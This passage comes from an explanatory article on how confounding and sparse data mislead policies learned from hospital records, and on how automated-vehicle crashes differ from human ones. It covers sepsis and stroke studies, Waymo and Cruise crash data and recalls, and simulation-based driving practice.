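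Averaging the weights within each group of arrivals can reveal this problem. Each average should be about 1, because a policy can change what happens to patients but not who arrives at the hospital. Here the average is 1 for the mild patients and 0 for the severe ones. But the check requires records that show which patients were severe.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) showed that a program searching for the policy with the best score can exploit the same flaw. In the paper's example, half of the situations offer one action that earns 1, while all the others earn 0. In the other half, every action loses either 1 or 5. The best possible policy averages 0. But a policy can score 1 by choosing actions missing from the log wherever the recorded results were poor, because only the successes then keep any weight. Some of those untried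 actions lose 5. Checking the policy on separate patients generally doesn't reveal the problem, because similar patients get no weight there either.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to allow an action only if somebody took it in a nearly identical recorded state. They tested this on a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, where they could measure each policy's true performance. On a scale from 0 for random treatment to 100 for the best policy found by trial and error, two earlier reweighting methods overestimated the policies they produced by about 16 points, while the new method's estimate was off by about 1 point. Liu and colleagues assume that nothing outside the recorded state influences both treatment and outcome, so their rule keeps the sickest patients in the average but doesn't correct for sickness that nobody recorded.

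Lack of data can also lead to the same bad advice. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which had almost never been tried on them, above aggressive treatment, which had a poor record. A pessimistic learner would avoid that error, but it would still be misled if doctors often withheld treatment from patients who were less ill than treated patients with similar records.

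Some researchers have used a simpler test. They plot the death rate against the gap between the dose the policy recommends and the dose the doctor gave. The policy looks good if deaths are lowest where the two doses agree. Gottesman and colleagues got this result for their learned policy, but also for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. Most of the recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses doctors gave, so a wide gap usually meant that the doctor had given a large dose, and large doses went to the sickest patients.

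### Estimating values without weights

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights altogether. A network learns the value of the new policy by repeatedly adjusting its estimates towards

Q(s, a) = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

for every recorded step, where the sum covers the treatments that the policy might choose next. The evaluator then averages the policy's value over the patients' starting states. Every recorded step contributes, even if the doctors later departed from the policy. In exchange, the result depends on the network's guesses about treatments that doctors rarely gave. A "doubly robust" estimate starts from these values and uses the weights to correct their errors. Neither method removes confounding by something missing from the state.

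Researchers often take the shortcut of reporting the value that the learning program assigned to its own policy. That number is biased upwards, because the program chose the policy for its high estimates. Estimates from a model fitted to the training data can be just as optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as 100 and death as −100, discounted over the stay. On that scale, the doctors' policy was worth about 30, and a policy with no deaths would be worth about 50. Their model's estimate for the learned policy was around 70, which would require saving every patient and sending them home much sooner.

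### The stroke study of 2026

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how an apparently solid gain can disappear. Rhee, who works for a medical AI company, used a registry of 129,033 stroke admissions to 20 large South Korean hospitals. The study included the 44,894 patients who were admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018 and had complete enough records.

Each patient's record contained two decisions, one soon after the stroke and one at discharge. The six options were combinations of clot-preventing drugs, with or without a statin. The outcome was disability three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward was higher for less disability, with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a nearly complete recovery. Rhee trained policies with conservative Q-learning and scored them with fitted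 Q-evaluation.

With the standard reward, the learned policy appeared slightly better than the doctors. Adding a penalty when a patient got markedly worse in the first 72 hours made the gain larger and the statistical evidence for it much stronger.

Rhee suspected that the reward mostly measured how ill patients had been on arrival. To test this, Rhee used a separate model to predict each patient's disability from 743 baseline facts, excluding treatment. The predictions accounted for 70% of the variation in disability. The new reward was the difference between actual and predicted disability, an adjustment known as residualisation.

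| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, prognosis removed | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

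The invented unit shows how residualisation works. In that unit, 42% of severe patients and 9% of mild patients died. At these rates, we would expect 35.4 deaths among the 100 treated patients, but 33 occurred, and 15.6 among the untreated, but 18 occurred. The drug now appears to reduce deaths by 4.8 percentage points. This estimate has the right direction but is smaller than the true 7.5 points, because the death rates used to make the predictions already include some of the drug's benefit.

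The logic of the test is sound. Subtracting a prediction that doesn't depend on treatment can change the estimate of a given policy's advantage over the doctors, but not the true advantage, because both would be treating the same patients. If the estimate falls sharply, a good part of it probably came from how sick the patients were.

The comparison in the stroke study is less clean than that, because each reward produced its own policy and the residualised rewards also left out the extra terms for death and recovery. The results also changed erratically at the intermediate steps. When Rhee removed prognosis from the disability score but not from the early worsening, the gain of 0.0101 became a loss of 0.0065. Removing it from both gave a gain of 0.0025. Swings of that size suggest that the original result was less certain than its p-value of 0.0002 implied.

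The initial gain of +0.0101 was also tiny, equal to about 0.06 of a point on the Rankin scale. Rhee counts one point, or 0.167 in these units, as the smallest clinically important change. After residualisation, the study could reliably detect only gains of about 0.006 or more, so smaller gains remain possible.

Reweighting was too unreliable to use, even with only two decisions per patient. For the policy trained on the standard reward, the effective sample size was about 94 of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was close to a quadrillion. Doctors prescribed an anticoagulant without a statin to only 2.5% of patients, but the policy recommended this far more often for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation as the least bad option.

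The learning program's own values were much worse. Over about 450 training runs, they were 5 to 131 times as high as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee adds that three widely cited studies reported learned policies outperforming doctors, but none reported a check by fitted Q-evaluation.

A separate analysis of the same registry shows that confounding can remain after statistical adjustment. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, anticoagulants still appeared to raise the rate of further strokes by one percentage point. Rhee warns against concluding that the drugs cause strokes. The patients who received them had been more severely ill, and only 527 patients did not receive them.

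The study is limited to one registry of specialist hospitals that mostly follow the guidelines, which leaves little room for improvement. It also hardly tests long sequences of treatment, because over 98% of the measurements were practically the same at both decisions. Rhee describes residualisation as a stress test, not a way of measuring a treatment's true effect, and estimates that it could hide up to 27% of a real benefit. Allowing for that would raise the +0.0033 in the table only to about +0.0045.

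### An effective sample of two patients

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more impressive gain on even weaker evidence. A language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight treatments for a sepsis patient. A second network then picks the one with the highest estimated value, preferring treatments on which its two estimates roughly agree.

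On 500 held-out patients, the doubly robust estimate was +0.881 for this policy and +0.667 for the doctors, with death counted as −1 and survival as +1 before discounting. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.091 to 0.300. Fitted Q-evaluation also gave the new policy a higher estimate than the doctors.

But the effective sample size was 1.9. One patient held two-thirds of the total weight, even though the team had capped each decision's ratio at 20, which affected 47% of the decisions. The narrow interval doesn't reflect this fragility, because it was calculated as if the fitted networks were exactly right. The same method valued random treatment at −1.498, worse than if every patient had died. The agreement between the two estimates is also weaker support than it seems, since the doubly robust estimate uses the other's predictions.

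Departing from what doctors do was only one cause of the small effective sample size. Even a simple network trained only to imitate doctors had an effective sample size of 2.5, because small differences between the network and the estimated behaviour policy multiply over a patient's stay.

| Policy | Patients in the test | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sepsis policy, Gottesman and colleagues | 3,855 | 25 at most |
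| Sepsis policy limited to recorded actions, Liu and colleagues | 2,995 | 437 |
| Stroke policy with standard reward, Rhee | 44,894 | 94 |
| Sepsis policy choosing among eight proposals, Pei and colleagues | 500 | 1.9 |
| Sepsis policy imitating doctors, Pei and colleagues | 500 | 2.5 |

Liu and colleagues did much better partly because they considered only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on a separate set of patients. A similar precaution made Pei and colleagues' results more modest. At a hospital in Beijing with 571 patients, they blended each policy with the doctors' own to keep the weights moderate, and the estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The two hospitals differ in other ways, but a policy closer to current practice is generally easier to evaluate and has less room to improve on it. Pei and colleagues say that their estimates are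 not measured changes in mortality and that any clinical use would need a prospective study.

### What better records, bounds and trials can establish

The records are still useful. Gottesman et al. argue that ignoring them would be like telling a doctor to learn nothing from colleagues. Researchers have three main ways to get closer to identifying cause and effect.

The most direct remedy is to record what the decision-maker knew. In the invented unit, adding one column corrects the answer. For sepsis, the log could include decisions to limit treatment and the doctor's own impression of the patient. Nanayakkara and colleagues used a model of the heart and blood vessels to estimate quantities that monitors don't measure directly, such as the resistance of the arteries. Such estimates can improve the description of the patient's state, but a model of the circulation can't recover a family's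 decision to limit treatment. Better records can remove the confounding that people have thought of but can't prove that none is left, so clinicians have to judge whether the list of recorded factors is complete. Better records also don't help if every severe patient got the same treatment, because there is nobody to compare them with.

Sensitivity analysis takes the missing factor as given and asks how strong it would have to be. One measure, the E-value, is calculated from the risk ratio, RR:

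E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the invented unit, treated patients died 33/18 = 1.83 times as often as untreated ones, which gives an E-value of about 3.1. To explain away the whole difference, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least about 3.1 with both treatment and death. Severity exceeds that threshold, since it was four times as common among treated patients, and severe patients were at least five times as likely to die. If clinicians could think of no factor that strong, they would have more reason to believe the treatment was harmful, though the calculation can't establish whether such a factor exists.

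An E-value can also give false comfort. Rhee's gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18, which looks very robust, yet the gain did not hold up once prognosis was removed. Rhee explains that an E-value covers unmeasured factors, while this bias came from measured severity that was built into the reward. The E-value of 18 is itself doubtful, because a policy's value is not a risk ratio and Rhee had to convert it with a non-standard formula that divides the gain by its standard error. The same gain has an E-value of anywhere from 18 to 302, depending on how one counts independent results.

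In a randomised trial, severity doesn't influence who gets treated. If doctors in the invented unit had assigned the drug by coin toss, both groups would have contained similar numbers of severe patients, and about 22.5% of the treated and 30% of the untreated would have died. This comparison would be fair even if nobody had recorded severity. A trial would need roughly 540 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

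A trial establishes the average effect of the options it compares, in the kind of patients it enrols. It can't cover 25 treatments in every possible state. Trials are also unavailable where the danger seems obvious. Caruana says of the pneumonia project that it would be unethical to collect the correct data on asthma, since that would mean withholding care from asthmatics to see how many died. Trials are possible where doctors are uncertain, and recent ones have tested the timing of anticoagulants after a stroke.

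### Did the flagged sepsis treatments cause harm?

Dead-end discovery flagged just over 12% of the treatments given to sepsis patients 24 hours before they died. These flags could mark harmful treatments or patients who were already dying. Fatemi and colleagues left the causal question to later work.

Their main argument that the actions caused harm is that survivors and non-survivors had similar scores before the first flag, which they say shows the two groups were not inherently different. But similar scores can't rule out a difference that a doctor noticed at the bedside and nobody recorded.

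The networks' own output offers a better starting point. The quantity that matters is the gap between the treatment given and the best alternative in the same state:

avoidable risk = max Q_D(s, a′) − Q_D(s, a)

If the treatment given scores −0.30 and the best alternative scores −0.28, the patient is in danger whatever the doctor does. If the best alternative instead scores −0.05, the treatment itself is suspect. The method flagged patients' states nearly as often as individual treatments, so many of the flags probably mark a dangerous situation rather than an unusually bad choice. Even a large gap between the two scores would only be a reason to investigate the treatment, because confounding can distort both.

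The next step would be to compare patients in the same state who received the flagged treatment with those who received the alternative, with enough in each group for an adequate effective sample size. The comparison would have to separate out patients whose care was being withdrawn, because Fatemi and colleagues' definition of death includes the point when staff disconnect life support or a patient asks to stop treatment. The last doses before such a decision did not necessarily cause the death. If the flagged treatment still had the higher death rate, and the E-value exceeded the strength of any plausible hidden factor, harm from the treatment would be the likelier explanation.

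Differences in habit between hospitals could add stronger evidence. If one hospital gives a flagged dose routinely and another rarely does, for reasons unrelated to how ill their patients are, comparing the hospitals is a little like randomly assigning patients to get the dose or not. That condition is hard to meet. Rhee tried this with hospitals' use of anticoagulants and had to discard the result, because in 10 of 28 checks patients' characteristics varied with the prescribing rate.

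The most convincing evidence would come from a randomised trial comparing the flagged treatment with its alternative, in patients for whom doctors consider both acceptable. If more patients died on the flagged treatment, that would show that it causes harm. Equal death rates in a large enough trial would suggest that the flag had been detecting patients who were already dying. Hospitals could also show the alarm to only some doctors, chosen at random. That would establish whether the alarm saves lives, but not which of the flagged treatments had been dangerous.

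## How machine accidents differ from human ones

Even if trials established the cause of every recorded accident, the records would still describe accidents that people had. Training a machine on them assumes that it will fail in the same situations as people do.

The number of crashes in a situation s depends on how often drivers meet it and how often they then fail:

crashes in s = encounters with s × P(crash | s, driver)

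Suppose drivers in a city encounter a child running into the road 10,000 times a year, and a closed motorway ramp equally often. They crash in 1% of the encounters with a child and 0.01% of those with a ramp, so the police files contain 100 crashes involving children and one at a ramp. Now suppose automated cars replace all the drivers. The cars react faster but are bad at reading temporary signs, so they crash in 0.1% of the encounters with a child and 1% of those with a ramp, which gives 10 crashes involving children and 100 at ramps. Engineers who had relied on the police files would have put nearly all their effort into preventing crashes involving children, the smaller problem for these cars.

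Reweighting the files would require somebody to know both failure rates, and one recorded ramp crash is too little to reweight.

A child in the road, black ice or another driver running a red light is a hazard for any car, whether a person or software is driving. Other accidents depend on the kind of driver. People get drunk, tired and distracted, while software can misread its sensors or apply a sensible rule where it makes no sense. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) covers 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance and about 35,000 of ordinary vehicles. Inattention or poor driving accounted for 19.8% of the crashes of ordinary vehicles and 1.8% of those of vehicles with automation or driver assistance.

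### Waymo's crashes by type

The most detailed figures come from Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes by human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles, with an interval from 87% to 99%. There was no significant increase in any of 11 crash types.

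Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table gives its figures for crashes that injured anyone, whoever was at fault. The human column is the number of crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo calculates it from police records and raises it to allow for unreported crashes.

| Crash type | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
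|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

All these differences are statistically significant. Waymo's cars also had fewer head-on crashes that set off an airbag, 9 against an expected 13, but that difference could be due to chance.

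The types of crashes differ almost as much as the total. Intersection collisions make up about 40% of human injury crashes but under 10% of Waymo's, while front-to-rear collisions make up about 17% of human injury crashes and half of Waymo's. An engineer who ranked hazards by human crash counts would put intersections first, although intersection collisions now cause few of the injuries in Waymo's crashes.

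Waymo's cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. That probably explains only part of the gap, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less common, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The figures exclude motorways, where Waymo had driven too little for a comparison. There is also no separate result for deaths, because Waymo considers its mileage too small to detect a difference.

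### What other comparisons found

Teoh and colleagues also found far fewer crashes in their independent study, but they could not establish a difference for cyclists because only three crashes involved them.

Few other companies publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types instead. ("ADS" stands for automated driving system.) Jang used federal reports from every company that files them, and a language model sorted the written accounts into standard crash types. The study compared 828 of these crashes, from 2021 to 2024, with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

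Crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of driverless-car crashes than of human ones. The driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on how serious an incident had to be to count. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56%. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind. Automated cars were also much more likely to be stationary when hit. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, they were stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars.

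The finding on single-vehicle crashes is firmer than the one on turns across a path, because Jang could check the model's sorting of single-vehicle crashes against coded fields, and the model's errors made the difference look smaller than it was. No such check exists for turns across a path. Under one alternative weighting of the human crashes, an upper bound calculated without the model's sorting did not rule out there being no difference.

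Jang also found problems with training a machine on these reports. Reversing crashes at first looked about ten times as common among automated cars as among human-driven ones. But all the automated cars' reversing crashes had counted as serious only because somebody towed the automated car, which operators do whenever a car can't resume driving by itself. The companies' wording also influenced the language model. In 26 crashes, the coded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7.

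Abdel-Aty and Ding's results look less favourable to machines. They matched each of 548 automated-car crashes in California with five human crashes at the same or similar places and times. Running off the road, broadside collisions and rear-end collisions were less typical of the automated cars, which broadly fits the later studies. But the odds that a crash had happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for automated cars, and the odds that the car had been turning were 1.99 times as high.

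Abdel-Aty and Ding describe these as conditions in which automated cars crash more often, but a comparison of crashes alone cannot show that. Suppose that, over the same distance, people have 10 crashes at dusk and 90 at other times, while automated cars have 5 at dusk and 10 at other times. The odds ratio is (5/10) / (10/90) = 4.5, even though the automated cars crash half as often as people do at dusk.

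Another reason to doubt the dusk result is that it reverses the pattern in the unmatched data, where dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5% of the automated and assisted crashes and 4.9% of the human ones. Since the matching already controlled for time of day, the estimate may depend on a small number of crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not test the result because they grouped dawn and dusk with daylight.

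Machines mostly do better in Jang's later figures on turning, but those figures cover only driverless cars turning across another vehicle's path. Many of the cars in Abdel-Aty and Ding's collection had a person driving. Of the 67 crashes in which an automated car ran into the back of another vehicle, 72% happened with the automation switched off. Jang did not try to reconcile the two studies.

### A pedestrian under the car

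On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with NHTSA, the driverless car moved to the right and braked hard but still hit her, then came to a stop.

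Cruise's software responded to a collision based on the type of impact. In many cases it pulled the car over, out of traffic. This time it wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over with the woman underneath. Citing an engineering firm's investigation, Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that she had fallen out of view of the car's laser sensor and that the car reached 7.7 mph.

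Human crash records could have prepared the car for the start of this accident, since a pedestrian thrown into another lane is a hazard for any driver. They would probably not have prepared it for what followed, when it ran the pedestrian over and then drove on in order to pull over, which is normally good advice after a crash. Some people also drive on after running somebody over, but they do it because they panic or want to escape, not as a safety measure.

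Near-misses would not have revealed the fault either, because it appeared only after a collision. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, counts 1,113 Cruise reports of conflicts with pedestrians, only five of which involved a collision.

Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. Its review of old driving data and simulations took about three weeks, partly because such circumstances are rare. All 950 driverless systems covered by the recall had the defect.

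### Closed lanes and hand signals

In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on motorways (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026, citing NHTSA's recall notice). Cars in San Francisco and Phoenix had entered closed zones several times. They drove past signs announcing the closures (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

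The problem returned in November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed motorway lanes and fail to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. California had barred the cars from its motorways days earlier. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, so the closed-lane incidents were lucky escapes or recoveries.

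People also crash in roadworks, and a learner could infer from those crashes that closed lanes are dangerous. But a sober, attentive driver rarely fails to notice that a lane is closed, so the records contain little about how to recognise a closed lane. Similarly, *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023) describes an earlier Cruise recall for software that could mispredict how articulated buses and lorries would move, although most drivers know that the back of such a bus follows the front.

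When one robotaxi misreads a sign, every car with the same software may misread it too, whereas one person's mistake is weak evidence about the next driver. But shared software also means that a single recorded incident can lead to a correction in every car.

However, the correction may not work. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining Waymo's fix for cars that drove past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

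### The same hazard, a different response

A response that works for a person may be wrong for a machine facing the same hazard. Suppose a child runs out 25 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 21 metres before braking starts, and would hit the child at about 43 km/h. A machine that reacts in 0.3 seconds would stop nearly 5 metres short of the child.

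In a log of human drivers, braking at this distance would almost always fail, and the recorded near-misses would come from people who swerved. An offline learner would conclude that swerving is safer, because the log only shows the results of braking late. For a machine that can brake at once, swerving is an unnecessary risk because it could end in a head-on collision.

People can also have the advantage, because they sometimes act on information that the log leaves out. A driver at a crossing may catch a pedestrian's eye, see her wave him on, and edge forward safely. The log contains the car's movement and perhaps the pedestrian's position, but not the glance. A machine that copied the movement would lack the information that made it safe. This is a form of the confounding that misleads systems that learn from hospital data.

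An automated car's quick reactions can cause problems because a human driver behind it may not react as quickly. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, examined twelve early accidents involving automated cars. The automated car was at fault in only one, and in most of the others the other driver apparently expected it to behave differently. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) describes a Cruise recall for software that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

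It isn't clear whether abrupt braking helps explain why Waymo's improvement is smallest for front-to-rear crashes. Jang found that automated cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, against 65% for human-driven cars, and sees no sign in these figures that automated cars' driving style makes them more likely to be hit. But a car hit while still slowing down doesn't count as stationary, so the figures don't rule out abrupt braking as a cause.

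### Testing a machine on fatal human crashes

Much of what human accident records contain also applies to machines. Tyres grip a wet road equally badly whether a person or a machine is driving. A hedge that hides a junction from a driver also hides it from a camera at the driver's eye level, and a drunk driver who runs a red light endangers an automated car as much as any other.

Waymo's results partly support this, since no crash type has shown a significant increase. But Kusano and colleagues took their 11 types from classifications of human crashes, so a new kind of machine failure would be counted under an existing type. The Cruise case, for example, could be counted simply as a pedestrian crash.

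Developers can keep the hazard from a human accident record and discard the driver's response. In a study published in 2021, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

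The 100% result is less impressive than it sounds. Speeding, drinking and distraction are leading causes of fatal crashes, so software that isn't prone to them prevents many crashes just by replacing the driver who caused them. The 82% result is more informative because the other driver still makes the mistake and the software has to respond to it.

Both figures come from the company and depend on how well the researchers could reconstruct each crash. The choice of cases also favours the machine, because human drivers had failed in every situation tested. The test leaves out crashes that the software would cause where people drive safely. A system could therefore avoid every fatal crash in the Chandler records and still drive into a closed lane.

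## Replacing dangerous exploration with simulation and human help

If nobody in a log steered onto the grass verge, we can't learn from the log whether the verge is firm or hides a ditch. Pessimism only keeps the car off it. Finding out takes new information, usually gathered through exploration, which here means driving a car onto the verge.

In a simulator, a learner can try steering onto the verge to avoid a truck without hurting anyone. It can also ask someone who knows the road. But the simulator may model the ditch beside the road incorrectly, and the person may not answer before the car reaches the truck.

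### Practising on a model's own failures

*World Engine* (2026), by Li, Chen and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and several other institutions, describes a training system of the same name that turns recorded drives into simulations in which self-driving cars can practise.

The process starts with a driving model trained to imitate people. The team runs it on each recorded scene while the other traffic moves exactly as it did in the recording, and flags any scene in which the planned path hits something or leaves the road. In the version built on the public nuPlan data, the model learned from about 52,000 scenes and then failed in 5,340 of them, roughly one in ten. The human drivers had come through those scenes safely, so police files could not have supplied a list of these failures. *RefineDrive* (2026) begins the same way, by collecting scenes in which a driving model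 causes a collision or leaves the road.

Next, the team rebuilds the failed scenes in three dimensions with a technique called Gaussian splatting. The technique represents a scene as many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded camera images and laser measurements. A computer can then draw the scene from positions where the real car never was. Because the vehicles and pedestrians are modelled separately from the background, the team can also move or remove them.

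A diffusion model then varies the traffic. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step into plausible paths for all the other road users. The team can steer it, for example by giving a neighbouring car a destination that makes it cut in, or by favouring paths that come close to a collision. One recorded scene can be turned into hundreds of different ones this way.

Finally, the driving model practises in these scenes by reinforcement learning. It learns to maximise

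E[R − λ Σ KL(π(· | oₜ) ‖ π_ref(· | oₜ))]

Here R is the total reward for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe margin, making progress and driving smoothly. π is the new policy, π_ref is the original imitator, and oₜ is what the sensors pick up at step t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from the imitator's, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

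If the imitator brakes half the time in some situation, raising that to 90% adds about 0.37 to the sum. If it brakes only 1% of the time, raising that to 90% adds about 3.8. The new policy therefore abandons a firm habit only if practice shows a large benefit. Offline learners use similar penalties because their logs don't contain the outcomes of unfamiliar actions. World Engine can simulate those outcomes, so its penalty mainly keeps the model from forgetting how to drive normally. Mixing ordinary recorded drives into the training serves the same purpose.

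### What practice added to the recordings

Li and colleagues tested the nuPlan version on 288 hazardous scenes from a separate part of the data. Each scene lasted four seconds, and the model passed if it neither hit anything nor left the road. The progress score reflects how far the car got along its route, and the overall score combines safety with progress.

| Further training after imitation | Scenes passed | Progress | Overall score |
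|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary recorded scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Hazardous recorded scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Simulated replays of hazardous scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Practice in hazardous scenes, without generated traffic | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Practice with generated traffic (the full system) | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The most important result for learning from logs alone comes from training on hazardous recorded scenes. This training raised the model's score from 47.1 to 59.2 when its plans were compared with recordings, but the model passed no more scenes when its own driving affected what happened next. A car that drifts slightly off the recorded path soon reaches positions the recording does not cover, and the model has to practice driving to encounter them.

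The full system reduced failures from about 76 scenes to 32. Some of that reduction came from more cautious driving, since adding generated traffic raised the pass rate by 11 points but lowered the progress score by 9. With simulated replays, the car passed about five fewer scenes than with the full system, a difference that could easily be chance, but it made much less progress.

The policy was both trained and tested in World Engine's own simulator, so a flaw in the simulator could make the policy look good in both. Li and colleagues estimate that the practice was worth about 14 times as much recorded data. They extrapolated to get that figure, because their largest set of recordings was only twice the size of the model's initial set.

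### Huawei's cars and 200 kilometres in Shanghai

The team then applied the method to a much stronger model, the one behind Huawei's driver-assistance system, which had already learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving in over 100 cities. They trained it further on a million generated clips and five million ordinary ones, then tested it in simulation on the computers that the production cars use.

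Collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5% across 643 hazardous scenarios. This was the largest of several reductions, though the project's website presents it as the general reduction in simulated collisions. In another 1,206 hazardous scenarios, collisions at intersections fell by 24.1% and those with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%. In nearly 11,000 ordinary scenarios, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% and those with stationary ones by 20.0%.

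The gain for pedestrians and cyclists was the smallest of the three in hazardous scenarios. Li and colleagues say their traffic model is least realistic for these road users, which may be the reason.

They also drove a car with the retrained model for about 200 km around Shanghai, on motorways and residential streets, by day and by night, and nobody had to take over. The original model needed one intervention, after a neighbouring driver began to merge without noticing the test car. The model tried to accelerate, and the other driver had to abandon the lane change.

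Such a short test provides almost no evidence about how often either model fails. By the rule of three, 200 km without an intervention is compatible with a true rate of one every 67 km. If both models were equally likely to need an intervention and only one occurred, there would be a 50% chance of it happening to the original model. Human drivers cover about 800,000 times the 200 km distance for each death.

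The drive does rule out a cruder failure, in which a policy that has learned to rely on quirks of rendered images goes wrong within minutes on a real street.

### Crashes, near-misses and the seesaw problem

Correcting failures can create new ones. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan calls this the seesaw problem. Engineers train a car on simulated variations of a fault, and later another aspect of the same fault appears, or a completely new fault. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they repeated their whole procedure, as several rounds of practice tended to make their smaller model unstable.

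Liu's group found that training works better on crashes and near-misses together than on crashes alone. In the group's simulations, near-misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes. Suppose a car has one crash and 1,000 near-misses. If further training prevents the crash but makes the car fail in 1% of the near-misses, it will crash ten times instead of once. Including near-misses in the training set penalises each of these new crashes, which training on crashes alone would not do.

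The group generated such situations in simulation and prioritized them in training. It then tested the result at Mcity, the university's test track, and the university reports a 90% improvement in safety. This is the most direct evidence so far that near-misses help a machine avoid crashes. However, the university's announcements don't include the original crash rate or how much of the gain was due to near-misses. The improvement could be from one crash in 1,000 dangerous encounters to one in 10,000, or from one in two to one in 20.

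The track may also have been much more dangerous than a normal road. In an earlier study by the group, described by Michigan Engineering (2023), a real car drove among virtual vehicles trained to create rare hazards. This is a good way to fit many hazards into a short test, but the improvement on public roads would depend on how often each hazard occurs there.

Near-misses also set a useful level of difficulty. If a simulated lorry blocks the whole road two metres ahead of a fast car, every action ends in a crash, so the learner cannot learn which one to choose. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) therefore trains a second vehicle to produce near-misses for the learner to practise on. The second vehicle becomes more aggressive as training goes on.

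*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compared three kinds of training. Policies trained on replayed traffic crashed in 18.7% of test runs, and those trained against hostile traffic crashed in 16.0%. Removing inescapable situations lowered the rate to 14.8%. This drop is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance, but training without those situations also took 27% fewer steps to get the crash rate below 16%.

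### Borrowing other drivers' mistakes

A program that can make simulated traffic as hostile as possible will generate attacks that no human driver would attempt, and a car trained against them will learn to avoid the wrong dangers. Crash databases can correct this because they record how people actually cause accidents.

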